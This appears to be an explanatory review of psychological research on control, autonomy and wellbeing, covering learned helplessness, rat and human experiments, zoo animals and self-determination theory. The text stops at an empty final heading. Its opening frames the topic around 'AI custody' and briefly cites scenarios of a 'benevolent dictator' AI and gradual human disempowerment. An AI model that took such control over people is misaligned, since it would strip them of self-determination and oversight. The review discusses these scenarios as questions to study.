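# Psychological evidence on wellbeing when personal control and autonomy are removed

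## What control, autonomy and wellbeing mean, and how their loss is studied

Psychologists who study personal control ask whether people fare worse when they can decide little of importance, even if someone else keeps them safe, fed and healthy. Researchers have studied control steadily since the 1950s, according to *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges* (Haidt and Rodin, 1999). Evidence on the question now comes from animal laboratories, nursing homes, prisons, monasteries and the courts that appoint guardians. Cases in which a person loses only the power to decide are hard to find, because people mostly lose control of their lives through illness, old age, poverty or imprisonment, each of which can itself harm them.

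The question also bears on AI custody, a future in which AI keeps people alive, safe and provided for while holding the decisive power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* include a "benevolent dictator" AI that runs society under strict rules with most people's approval. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose decisive power without any sudden takeover, as machines outcompete them in work, decision-making and even companionship. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute among AI leaders over whether humans should willingly step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

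### Control as a difference between two probabilities

In ordinary speech "control" can mean power, supervision or self-restraint. Experimenters use it more narrowly. On the definition that Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, set out, a person controls an outcome when its probability if they act differs from its probability if they do not. Msetfi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, write the difference as ΔP ("delta P"):

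ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

When ΔP is 1, the outcome always follows the act and never occurs without it. A negative value also means the person has control, because they can make the outcome more likely by not acting. When ΔP is zero, acting does not change the probability of the outcome.

Suppose a nurse comes within ten minutes on 75 of every 100 occasions when a care-home resident presses her call bell, and on 75 of every 100 similar occasions when she doesn't, because nurses pass on their rounds. Then ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The resident usually sees a nurse but has no control over whether one comes. If a nurse came on only 25 of every 100 occasions without the bell, ΔP would be 0.50. Msetfi and colleagues used a phone app in which 106 students could press a button and then might or might not hear a sound. For some students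 the sound came with probability 0.25 whether or not they pressed, and for others with probability 0.75. As in the first nurse example, neither group had any control.

People easily miss what happens when they do not act. A resident who tracks only how often a nurse comes after she rings the bell will see 75 per cent and conclude that the bell works. Baratta and colleagues call that pairing contiguity, and reserve "contingency" for the comparison of the probabilities with and without the act. To learn about contingency, she also has to notice how often a nurse comes when she has not rung.

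Good outcomes and control are therefore separate quantities. An institution could deliver every meal hot and on time while ΔP stayed at zero. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* accepts that an uncontrollable environment may be benign for a while, but argues that people need a controllable one once new threats or opportunities arise. The formula also covers only one act and one outcome, and it doesn't account for how much the outcome matters. Someone may have complete control over her radio and none over where she lives, and ΔP gives no basis for deciding which of these to count.

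### Beliefs about control, and autonomy

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence outcomes, whether or not they actually can. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, analysed more than 100 related terms, sorting them in part by whether they concern objective control, subjective control or the experience of control. Two of the most common are locus of control (whether someone thinks that events depend on them or on outside forces) and self-efficacy (whether they think they can do what is required). Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, treat both as forms of perceived control. The two can still differ in the same person. For example, a man may be sure that exercise would get him walking again but doubt that he can manage the exercise.

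Researchers measure perceived control in two ways. In Msetfi and colleagues' app, students rated their control on a wheel from −100 to 100. Because the experimenters had set ΔP, they could check each rating's accuracy. Large surveys instead use general questionnaires such as the Sense of Control Scale, which *The Relationship Between Social Class and Generalized Trust* describes as having 12 statements, including "Other people determine most of what I can and cannot do". A prisoner who agrees with that statement may be right, so researchers can't tell from the questionnaire alone whether a low score reflects a gloomy outlook or an accurate view of one's circumstances.

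Psychologists also disagree about whether a loss of control can matter if the person affected doesn't notice it. Haidt and Rodin quote the psychologist Ellen Langer's view that gaining or losing control matters psychologically only if the person believes, rightly or wrongly, that it has happened. They think this view is too narrow, and point to sociologists since Durkheim who have traced effects on people to social structures that those people are often unaware of.

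The psychologist James Averill used "control" more broadly. In a 1973 review, which he looked back on in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Averill, 1983), he distinguished three kinds of control, which were acting directly on the environment, having a choice among courses of action, and reducing uncertainty or finding meaning in what happens. A patient who knows exactly when an injection is coming has some of the third kind, which Averill called cognitive control, but she has no control in the contingency sense because knowing the time doesn't affect the injection.

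Unlike ΔP, which concerns what an action brings about, autonomy concerns how a person regards their own action. In self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation, it means acting willingly and endorsing what one does. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, rank the reasons for doing something that is not enjoyable in itself by how far the person has made them their own. The least autonomous is external regulation, where someone acts for a reward or to escape a penalty. Acting to avoid guilt or disapproval ("introjected" regulation) is only a little more autonomous, because the person is still acting under pressure, though it now comes from within. It is more autonomous to act because one thinks the thing worth doing, and most autonomous to act because it fits with the rest of what one values.

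Ryan and Deci also separate autonomy from independence, which means not relying on others, because someone can willingly depend on a partner. Writers on elder care define these terms differently. In *Living with Uncertainty*, a study of older people living at home in Sweden, self-determination is deciding according to one's own will, independence is how one carries the decision out, and both are aspects of autonomy. *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* makes a similar distinction between deciding and executing. The word "control" is even easier to misread, because self-determination theorists often use it for the experience of *being* controlled, which is close to the opposite of control in the contingency sense. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023) use "control" to mean coercion, pressure and having one's voice ignored when they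 relate it to wellbeing in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*.

### One day in a care home

Ruth, an imaginary 84-year-old resident of an American nursing home, wakes at half past eight because she has told the staff that she likes to sleep late. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities* gives her the right to choose her sleeping and waking times, and she has control over them because the aide does come later when she asks. Ruth cannot manage buttons, so the aide dresses her in the blue cardigan she picked. She has control and autonomy without independence, because she makes the decision and someone else carries it out.

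Perceived control can differ from actual control. Ruth ticks fish on her menu card one evening and gets it for lunch the next day. She believes that her tick brought the fish, but the kitchen stopped reading the cards weeks ago and sends everyone fish on Fridays. She therefore perceives control over her lunch but has none. In her room, she sits in the cold because she wrongly assumes that the staff have locked the thermostat, so she has control that she doesn't perceive.

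A care home resident walks the length of the corridor in the afternoon without help. She hates it and does it because she cannot bear the physiotherapist's disapproval, so she is independent but has little autonomy. She gladly gave up cooking when she moved in and lets others do it for her. Bradshaw and colleagues call this willing dependence autonomous reliance, and cite a resident in an earlier study for whom dependence was "a feeling of safety".

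In the evening the residents' council asks the manager to keep the dining room open until nine, and the manager says no. Federal rules require the home to consider the council's views, act promptly on its grievances and recommendations, and be able to show its response and the reasons for it, but the home need not do what the council asks. Ruth and her neighbours lack political power here, meaning a share in making the rules they live under. They still have it as citizens, because they can vote in public elections, but inside the home they can only petition, even if they are given more choices at breakfast.

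The contingency definition fits political power poorly. One vote among thousands almost never changes the result, so ΔP is close to zero for a single voter, even though the voters together decide the result. Haidt and Rodin draw on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of collective efficacy, a group's shared belief that it can get results by acting together. This is perceived control at the level of a group, and the group's belief can be wrong, just as an individual's can.

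Research in care homes tends to focus on daily choices more than on major decisions. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, a review, lists the daily matters that residents want to decide for themselves: when to get up, what to wear, what and when to eat, and whom to share a room with. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, another review, describes accounts that centre on daily activities and leave out major, infrequent decisions. Studies based on such accounts measure a real part of autonomy, but they provide indirect evidence about what happens when people lose control over important decisions.

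### How researchers measure wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it, and it cannot be measured directly. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides self-reported wellbeing into three components. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life, usually measured by asking how satisfied they are with it as a whole. Affect is how a person feels at a particular time, and questions about it are most accurate when they cover a short period such as the past day. Eudaimonia is the sense of living well, of doing worthwhile things and being competent, growing and autonomous.

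If a researcher measures wellbeing partly by whether a person feels autonomous, taking autonomy away lowers the score by definition, so the study hasn't tested whether losing autonomy harms wellbeing. Bradshaw and colleagues run some of this risk when they count residents' willing reliance on staff among the outcomes that autonomy might improve. Measures of wellbeing that exclude autonomy provide a cleaner test.

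Clinicians and researchers count symptoms, often with a questionnaire such as the Beck Depression Inventory, but the labels can mislead. Msetfi and colleagues classed students as mildly depressed if they scored above 5, a cut-off near the middle of most samples and well below the level that would suggest a diagnosis. Functioning covers what a person can do, such as walk, dress, remember appointments or hold a job. Survival is the hardest measure to dispute but also the crudest, because people can live long and be miserable.

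These measures can conflict for the same person. A locked door may save a confused resident from a fatal fall but leave her in tears every afternoon. A heavily sedated patient may show few signs of distress but be unable to do anything. Someone who has spent twenty years in an institution may report being satisfied because they have stopped expecting much, so an outsider has to decide whether to believe the report.

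### What each kind of study can show

The yoked experiment isolates control better than any other design. Two subjects receive identical events, but only one can influence them. In Baratta and colleagues' version, a rat can end each shock to its tail by turning a wheel. Its partner gets a shock of the same length, but its wheel does nothing. A third rat sits in the same apparatus and gets no shock. Because the shocks match, any difference between the first two rats must come from control. The unshocked rat provides a baseline for measuring the effects of shock itself. Experimenters have adapted the method for people, using loud noise instead of shock. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* describes a version in which one group can stop 30 loud tones, a yoked group cannot, and a comparison group just listens to them, so the experiment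 has no baseline without noise.

Yoking is precise, but it needs a short, repeatable event that an experimenter can switch on and off. Baratta and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to yoke even restraint or isolation. Researchers also cannot use the method to match two people's lives over ten years.

In a randomized field trial, researchers randomly choose which residents, wards or homes get more control, then compare them with the rest. Random assignment evens out differences in age, illness and temperament when there are enough residents, wards or homes, but not reliably when the trial compares only two floors of one building. The treatment also rarely changes control alone, because staff who offer choices spend more time talking to residents. Such trials are scarce. Bradshaw and colleagues searched the literature on autonomy in residential aged care in May 2022 and found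 only two, too few to combine their results.

In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who gains or loses control, as when a court closes an institution or a new law gives some people back the right to manage their own money. Researchers can use such events to study large changes that no ethics committee would let them impose. The evidence is convincing to the extent that the event affected people regardless of how they were already doing and changed little besides their control. The second condition is hard to meet when a hospital closes, because a patient's housing, company and income change in the same week.

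In cohort studies, researchers follow the same people for years, recording, for example, their perceived control at the start and any deaths later. These studies can cover outcomes that experiments cannot, and they establish which came first. Their weakness is confounding, in which another factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Illness, for example, can both take away a person's control and shorten their life. Researchers adjust for the illnesses they have measured, but unmeasured ones may still bias the results. Surveying people only once provides even weaker evidence, because researchers can't tell whether overbearing staff made a resident depressed or depression made the staff seem more overbearing.

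Studies using any of these designs usually report their results as one of two numbers. A correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Bradshaw and colleagues treat 0.10 as relatively small, 0.20 as typical and 0.30 as relatively large. Even at 0.30, differences in one quantity account for only 9 per cent (0.30 squared) of the variation in the other. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. If 20 of 100 residents with little control die within a year, compared with 10 of 100 with more, the odds are 20/80 and 10/90, so the odds ratio is 2.25, although the risk of death is only twice as high in the first group.

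Interviews do not produce such numbers, but they can show what a loss of control consists of, including details that a researcher writing a questionnaire may not have thought to ask about. In the material that Bradshaw and colleagues collected, one resident described asking for the toilet and staff telling her that she had been a couple of hours ago. An interviewer cannot tell from this how common such treatment is or how it affects people over time, and some people with the most to report will keep quiet. Residents in the same material put up with how staff treated them because they depended on the staff and were afraid of seeming to whine.

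## Learned helplessness and its revision into learned control

The yoked experiment grew out of an accidental finding. In the mid-1960s Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, were teaching dogs to fear a tone by following it with a shock to the feet. After 64 of these pairings they moved the dogs to a shuttlebox, a cage with a barrier across the middle, where a dog can end a shock by jumping to the other side. Untrained dogs learn this easily, but Baratta and colleagues recount that most of these dogs never did. Overmier and another student, Martin Seligman, then left out the tone and gave only the shocks, and the dogs still failed to learn.

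### The dog experiments

Either the shocks themselves or the inability to stop them might have harmed the dogs. To separate these explanations, Seligman and Steven Maier ran an experiment in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the two-day procedure.

On the first day every dog hung in a hammock. Dogs in the escape group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each yoked dog got the same shocks as its partner, but pressing its panel did nothing. The remaining eight dogs got no shocks.

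Twenty-four hours later, all the dogs went into the shuttlebox. In the usual version of this test, a light dims, and a dog that jumps within ten seconds avoids the shock. Otherwise the shock comes on and lasts until the dog jumps or a minute has passed since the light dimmed. The dogs from the escape group and the unshocked dogs jumped readily, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped. A typical helpless dog ran about for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock stopped.

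Uncontrollable shock did not make every dog helpless. The researchers gave such shocks to about 150 dogs between 1965 and 1969, and a third of them later escaped as efficiently as dogs with no earlier shocks. About 5 per cent of the dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that these differences came from the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory. The helpless dogs were able to jump, because even after sitting through repeated shocks, they would often bound across the box when an experimenter opened the far door at the end of the session. They had not got used to the pain either, since a stronger shock did not get them moving.

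Earlier experience of control protected dogs from helplessness. Maier and Seligman gave some dogs ten trials in the shuttlebox before the uncontrollable shocks, and these dogs escaped normally when they returned to it. The researchers called this protection immunization. They also cured three persistently helpless dogs by dragging them back and forth across the shuttlebox on leashes, so that each crossing ended the shock. The dogs began to cross on their own after 20, 35 and 50 forced crossings, and their recovery lasted.

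### The original theory and its gaps

Maier and Seligman concluded that the yoked dogs learned in the hammock that the shock was equally likely to stop whatever they did (ΔP was zero), then wrongly expected the same of later shocks. This expectation took away their reason to try and made it harder for them to recognize when a response had worked. About a third of the dogs that had been through uncontrollable shock jumped the barrier once, ended the shock, and then went back to sitting through later ones.

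In learned helplessness theory, the harm comes from lack of control, and shock is one example of an uncontrollable event. Maier and Seligman therefore predicted that giving an animal food regardless of what it did would interfere with its later efforts to get food. If the same were true of people, a person living a comfortable life in which nothing depended on their actions would learn to stop acting.

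Some results fitted the theory badly. Dogs were helpless 24 hours after a single session of shocks but normal after 48, which is surprisingly soon for a learned expectation to fade. However, dogs that went through several sessions still failed to escape a week later, as did rats after only one session. Uncontrollable shock also made animals eat and drink less, sleep badly and react more fearfully, and it is hard to see why a belief that effort is useless would disturb sleep.

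The results of the original experiment also fit another explanation, that any prolonged shock causes passivity and control cancels the effect. The researchers had instead taken controllable shock to be harmless, because the dogs that could stop the shocks behaved like dogs that had received none. They therefore looked for what had made the yoked dogs passive.

### How control protects a rat

Research on rats' brains eventually persuaded Maier and Seligman to reverse their theory. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they argued that animals respond to prolonged harm with passivity and fear by default, and that learning they have control cancels this response. Baratta and colleagues, including Maier and Seligman, set out the evidence for this revised account, called learned control.

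The default response depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in a rat's brainstem. Roughly a third of them release serotonin, a chemical messenger, into regions that govern fear, flight and the learning of new actions. Uncontrollable shock activates these serotonin cells strongly, while identical shock that the rat can control does not. If experimenters destroy the nucleus, or inhibit its serotonin cells during the shocks, uncontrollable shock no longer makes rats passive. If they activate the cells with a drug, rats that have had no shock behave as though they had received uncontrollable shock.

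The raphe nucleus is probably too small to detect whether turning a wheel stops a shock, and it lacks the necessary information about touch and movement. The brain regions that respond to threat excite it equally whether or not the rat has control. But when the rat has control, neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, activate inhibitory cells in the nucleus, which quieten its serotonin cells.

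Experimenters tested this by first silencing the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. The rats learned as quickly as usual and ended each shock, but afterwards they froze in fear and escaped poorly from the shuttlebox, as yoked rats do. Silencing the same area in yoked or unshocked rats changed nothing. The experimenters then activated the area in rats whose wheels did not stop the shocks. These rats had a muted serotonin response and later escaped well. In rats, then, prefrontal activity during the shock provides the protection, and control normally produces that activity.

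The circuit also helps to explain why helplessness fades. Uncontrollable shock keeps serotonin high in the raphe nucleus for so long that it desensitizes the receptors that normally inhibit the serotonin cells. While these receptors are less sensitive, even five minutes with a young rat triggers a large release of serotonin. The receptors recover within a few days, and so does the rat's behaviour. It is less clear how this explains the dogs that were still helpless a week after repeated sessions.

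Immunization seems to work by changing the pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the raphe nucleus. Uncontrollable shock normally doesn't activate that pathway, but it does in rats that controlled shocks a week earlier. When experimenters stopped the prefrontal cortex from making new proteins after a session of controllable shock, rats still got the immediate benefit of control but no later protection.

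The protection can last a long time and extend to other kinds of harm. Rats that controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later, as adults. In another experiment, rats that had controlled shocks coped better a week later when another rat overpowered them (social defeat), even though different experimenters ran that part on a different floor of the building. Control also made rats more persistent. When several rats competed for one warm spot on a cold cage floor, those that had controlled shocks pushed back more often and held the spot longer than rats that had never been shocked.

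Immunization requires exposure to some harm. When experimenters activated the prefrontal cortex in rats that were not receiving shocks, the rats gained no protection against later shocks.

### The limits of that protection

Controllable shock is still stressful. Rats' stress hormones rise as high, and for as long, with control as without it. Control also makes no difference to the response of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate, or to many immune responses. With or without control, rats lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less on exercise wheels. Control prevents only the effects that depend on the circuits it changes, chiefly fear and passivity. Other species may differ. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (2023), a review, describes an experiment by Hanson and colleagues in which monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant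 noise had similar levels of the stress hormone cortisol to monkeys that heard no noise.

Until recently, nearly all the rats in this research were male. When Baratta and colleagues tested females, control did not protect them. The females turned the wheel as efficiently as males, but afterwards they were as fearful and passive as females without control, and their serotonin cells had responded just as strongly.

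The reason seems to be how the females learned to turn the wheel. Animals have a goal-directed learning system, which tracks whether an action causes an outcome, and a habit system, which ties an action to a situation regardless of its consequences. A driver brakes at a red light out of habit, but has to keep thinking about the effect of each move when overtaking another car. Male rats learned the wheel with the goal-directed system, while females mostly used the habit system, apparently because dopamine, another chemical messenger, stayed high in the females' prefrontal cortex throughout the session. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, females shifted to the goal-directed system and control protected them too.

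A rat can have complete control over a shock without that control protecting it. Baratta and colleagues do not know whether men and women differ in a similar way. They conclude that people in therapy may gain more from learning to judge what their actions can change than from acquiring good habits.

### Tests on people

Hiroto repeated the dog experiment with college students in 1974, using loud noise in place of shock and a button in place of the panel. All three groups then had a task in which they could end a noise by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other. Most of the yoked students put up with the noise. Students in every group did worse if Hiroto had told them that the task depended on chance, so an instruction could have some of the same effect as a real lack of control.

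In four further experiments, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that helplessness spread from one kind of task to another. Students exposed to inescapable noise solved fewer anagrams, and students who had struggled with insoluble problems later failed to escape noise. Miller and Seligman gave students anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same order. Students who had been unable to stop a noise needed about seven correct answers in a row before they noticed the pattern, compared with three or four for most of the others.

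Unlike dogs, people can explain why they gave up. After Thornton and Jacobs gave students inescapable shocks, 60 per cent of those who then failed to act said trying was pointless because they had no control. Believing they have control can also protect people, since students who wrongly thought they could switch off a noise coped as well as students who could. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, stress the explanations people give themselves. A student who blames a failure on her own lack of ability, and thinks this is permanent and affects everything she does, has more reason to give up on other tasks than one who blames a badly designed puzzle.

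More recent attempts to copy the animal design have had mixed results. Meine, Schüler and colleagues (2020), in *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans*, ran two studies. In the first, people who could stop an unpleasant stimulus knew they had more control than their yoked partners, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how helpless they felt or how well they escaped later. In the second, with 98 participants, those with control had to discover how to use it. This time the yoked group felt more helpless and became less efficient as a later escape task went on. Rather than becoming passive, they moved around more than the group that had had control, but less effectively. Mood worsened by about the same amount in both groups.

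*Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (2025) used an adapted version of that task. Participants received pairs of electric shocks and bursts of white noise until a shape appeared on the screen. Those with control could end the trial by pressing the right key for that shape, which they learned by trial and error. Having control made people feel less helpless, though still more helpless than people who had faced no stress. It also reduced negative feelings in women, contrary to what the results in female rats would suggest. Changes in people's sense of control during the task predicted their reactions even after accounting for whether they actually had control.

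Two studies from 2026 focus on perceived control, which makes it harder to tell what actual control does. In *Perceived control as a resilience factor*, all participants did an uncontrollable task, and the researchers grouped them by how much control they thought they had. Because nobody had any control, any differences between the groups must come from the participants themselves or from their beliefs. *Sense of control buffers against stress* linked a stronger feeling of control to lower stress, even after accounting for how often participants won rewards. But the researchers varied the task's difficulty and kept it controllable throughout.

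Uncontrollable events may also affect how well people think. *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability* (2026) cites experiments in which a run of unsolvable tasks left people less able to control their attention and less flexible in their thinking. The review *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* (2025) describes an experiment with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore its meaning. People did better after controllable stress that they found moderately intense, and worse after uncontrollable or extreme stress.

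Brain imaging provides evidence that people share parts of the circuit found in rats. Kerr, McLaren and colleagues (2012), in *Controllability Modulates the Anticipatory Response in the Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned 21 people with a snake phobia while they waited to see whether a snake video would play. On some trials they could prevent the video by pressing a button fast enough, and on others their speed made no difference. The experimenters adjusted the time limit so that people saw about half the videos either way. The lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex was more active when people had a chance of preventing the video. But they also pressed faster on those trials, so some of the extra activity might reflect effort.

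Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, studied the response to the harm itself. Their participants watched two circles drift around a screen and received a mild shock and a loud buzz whenever the circles touched. One group could end the shock early by pressing a button repeatedly, and a yoked group could not. Control reduced activity in two regions involved in anxiety, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and the anterior insula. Evidence that control increased prefrontal activity was weak and appeared only when the researchers relaxed their statistical threshold. Sweating, a sign of bodily arousal, was the same in both groups, much as the rats' stress hormones were.

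The human experiments are good evidence that control over something unpleasant changes how helpless people feel, and weaker evidence that losing that control makes them passive. The experiments last an hour or two at most, and the participants have agreed to take part and know that the experiment will end.

### Unearned rewards

All of these experiments involve something unpleasant, so they cannot show which version of the theory applies to a comfortable life. Food that arrives regardless of what an animal does is a better test, because it should make the animal helpless if lack of control causes helplessness, but not if prolonged harm does.

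In 1973, Engberg and colleagues tested whether free food makes pigeons slower to learn a new task. Some pigeons pressed a treadle for food while others got food whatever they did. All of them were then tested on learning to peck a lighted key. Those that had worked for their food learned fastest, and those that had got it free learned slowest. Critics objected that pigeons tend to peck at any light that signals food, whether or not pecking produces it, and that the free-fed birds might just have learned to stand by the food hopper. A year later, Welker trained birds on the key and tested them on the treadle. Free food still slowed learning, and the effect was bigger when the birds had to press three times for each reward. In 1976, Goodkin reported that free food also made hungry animals slower to learn to escape shock.

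These results give the original theory some support, but slow learning is very different from the fear and poor sleep of a shocked rat. A pigeon that has always found food in the hopper has little reason to investigate a treadle, and it may be content.

Studies conflict on whether uncontrollable rewards make people helpless. Maier and Seligman counted insoluble problems as an experience of uncontrollable reward, but being told repeatedly that one is wrong is unpleasant. In *Learned Helplessness*, Benson (1975) instead told people they were right whatever answer they gave to insoluble problems. This unearned success did not make them helpless, while uncontrollable unpleasant events did. However, Lamb (1982), in *The Use of Verbal and Concrete Positive Reinforcement to Induce Learned Helplessness*, refers to other studies in which unearned rewards did cause helplessness.

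People in Benson's experiment who were told that they were right every time presumably thought they were solving the problems, so they had no control but perceived a great deal of it. Ly and colleagues discuss evidence that frequent rewards can by themselves encourage a belief in control. Benson's experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who know that good things will come to them whatever they do.

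Studies of young monkeys come closer to that situation. Ly and colleagues describe experiments in which some monkeys controlled the delivery of treats as they grew up, while others received treats regardless of what they did. The monkeys with control later coped more actively with stress. Those without it were more anxious in new situations and explored less, although nothing bad had happened to either group. These results seem to conflict with the finding that rats gained no protection from prefrontal activity without shock. Months of growing up with control may have effects that one laboratory session cannot, or monkeys may differ from rats.

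### Captive animals

According to Maier and Seligman, Charles Stroebel trained rhesus monkeys in the 1960s to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and also controlled loud noise, annoying light and mild shocks. He then retracted the lever so that the monkeys could see it but not press it, and gave them no further physical stressors. The monkeys first tried frantically to use the lever. Then their daily body rhythms broke down, their fur became matted, and they grew weak and listless. Two spent hours catching imaginary insects and three pulled out their hair. The monkeys alternated between repetitive movements and an almost total lack of interest in their surroundings.

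The monkeys' decline is weaker evidence than it seems that losing control is harmful even when nothing else goes wrong. They had learned to expect heat, noise and shocks in the chamber, and they had just lost their only means of stopping them. They could not know that these stressors would not return, so constant fear could account for much of the decline. Maier and Seligman also describe no comparison group that kept a working lever while the stressors stopped. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of losing control from the effect of losing a familiar activity.

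Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available beside them, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Ly and colleagues cite experiments in which both animals and people preferred having a choice even when it took more effort and brought no better reward. They suggest that choosing is itself rewarding, and note that the prospect of a choice activates parts of the human brain that respond to rewards. But an animal that works for food could have other motives. It may be checking whether a second source is reliable, or it may have little else to do. A preference for choice also doesn't establish that an animal will suffer without it.

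Zoos provide limited evidence on how losing control affects wellbeing, even though their animals are fed and protected but decide very little. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* notes that most research on control has tested whether animals can start or stop a stimulus, and has not looked at choice. Choice is also hard to isolate in a zoo. If keepers open a door so that a bear can choose between two enclosures, they also give it more space and more to explore, either of which could reduce its pacing. Comparing lifespans in zoos and the wild reveals even less about control, because zoos remove predators and hunger and provide vets, but also restrict movement and change the company an animal keeps.

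### Whether a safe life needs control

According to the revised theory, passivity is a response to prolonged harm, and control cancels that response. A person who is never harmed therefore has no reason to become helpless, even without control. This removes what had been the best laboratory argument that a safe life without control must end in apathy. It doesn't show that such a life would go well, because the theory covers fear and passivity but hardly covers boredom, pride or the wish to do something worthwhile.

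The theory is also reassuring only while nothing bad happens, and few lives are like that. Someone with guaranteed food, shelter and medical care can still lose a friend, face humiliation or develop an incurable illness. In male rats, social defeat produced much the same serotonin response and passivity as uncontrollable shock. Baratta and colleagues warn that people who experience only positive events may never become immunized against adversity. Someone shielded from every difficulty might be content for years and then cope badly with the first serious one, just as the monkeys that had never controlled their treats coped badly when they faced something new.

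A single session with a wheel that stopped shocks protected male rats for eight weeks, even though they controlled nothing else in their lives, including whether they were shocked at all. If people are similar, they could get this protection by regularly overcoming real difficulties, even while someone else makes all the large decisions. The shock experiments support giving people problems of their own to solve, but they provide no evidence on whether people also need a say in how others run their lives.

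## Self-determination theory and the need for autonomy

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the American psychologists who founded self-determination theory, argue that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. They think people need more than safety and the power to stop bad things happening. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation, Well-Being, and Performance* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) defines competence as feeling effective and relatedness as feeling cared for and connected to others.

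The theory began in the 1970s with experiments on rewards. Experimenters gave people an interesting task, such as a puzzle, rewarded some of them for it, and then observed how much each person kept doing it when free to stop. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies and reported the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Rewarding people simply for working on a task reduced how much they later chose to do it (*d* = −0.40), so about two-thirds of the unrewarded people did more of the task than the average rewarded person. People's reported interest in the task fell less (*d* = −0.15). Deci and Ryan's explanation was that a reward can make people feel that someone else is directing them.

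### What makes something a need

Self-determination theory counts something as a need only if satisfying it is essential to psychological growth and wellbeing and thwarting it does harm. Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022) call need satisfaction a "nutriment" in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*. As with a vitamin, a person can suffer from a shortage without craving what is missing. Deci and Ryan therefore expect autonomy to matter in every culture, even to people who place no value on it, although critics call it a Western ideal.

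Other proposed needs have failed to meet this standard. *Future directions for self-determination theory* (Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan, 2025) describes research on benevolence, the sense of doing good for others. People feel better when they have it, but those who get no chance to do good may be no worse off psychologically. Martela and Ryan therefore classed benevolence as an "enhancement" need rather than one whose absence does harm. If people who lost autonomy but remained safe missed out on some satisfaction without otherwise suffering, autonomy would also be an enhancement need.

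### One rule, four reasons

Suppose a hostel requires every resident to work in its vegetable garden for an hour a day. Marta goes because residents who skip it lose their evening pass. Piotr goes because he would feel ashamed to eat vegetables that other people had grown. Leila finds digging dull but goes because she thinks the hostel should grow its own food. Sam loves gardening and would work there even without the rule.

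Marta's motivation is external regulation, and Piotr's is introjected regulation. Self-determination theorists call both controlled motivation. They count Leila and Sam as autonomously motivated, Leila because she accepts the purpose of the work (identified regulation) and Sam because he enjoys it (intrinsic motivation). If Leila also saw growing food as part of who she is, her motivation would be integrated regulation, which theorists place between identified regulation and intrinsic motivation.

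All four residents do the same work and none of them can change the rule, so they would score the same on a measure of control over it. Self-determination theory still predicts that Leila and Sam will fare better than Marta and Piotr, and that Marta will stop doing the work as soon as nobody is checking.

Marta might come to see the garden as Leila does. Deci and Ryan call this internalization, and think it depends heavily on how those in charge behave. Following Slemp and colleagues' list of behaviours that support autonomy, the warden could explain why the hostel grows food, accept that digging in the rain is miserable, let residents decide how to do the work, and avoid threats, bribes and words like "must". The warden can do all this and still keep the rule. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024), in *Need Support and Need Thwarting*, make the same point about teachers, who can support children's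 autonomy without giving in to every demand.

Obedience, like dependence, is therefore compatible with autonomy. A nun who willingly keeps a vow of obedience follows orders but endorses what she is doing. Autonomy also does not require people to choose for themselves. *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth* (Vite, Patall and Chen, 2024) excluded studies that measured autonomy only by opportunities for choice, because a person can endorse a choice that somebody else made.

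Under this definition, the fact that many people live happily among close obligations does not count against the theory. It also means that evidence about autonomy is not necessarily evidence about how much power people have. Leila, for example, could score high on autonomy in a hostel where the warden decides everything.

### Unmet needs and thwarted needs

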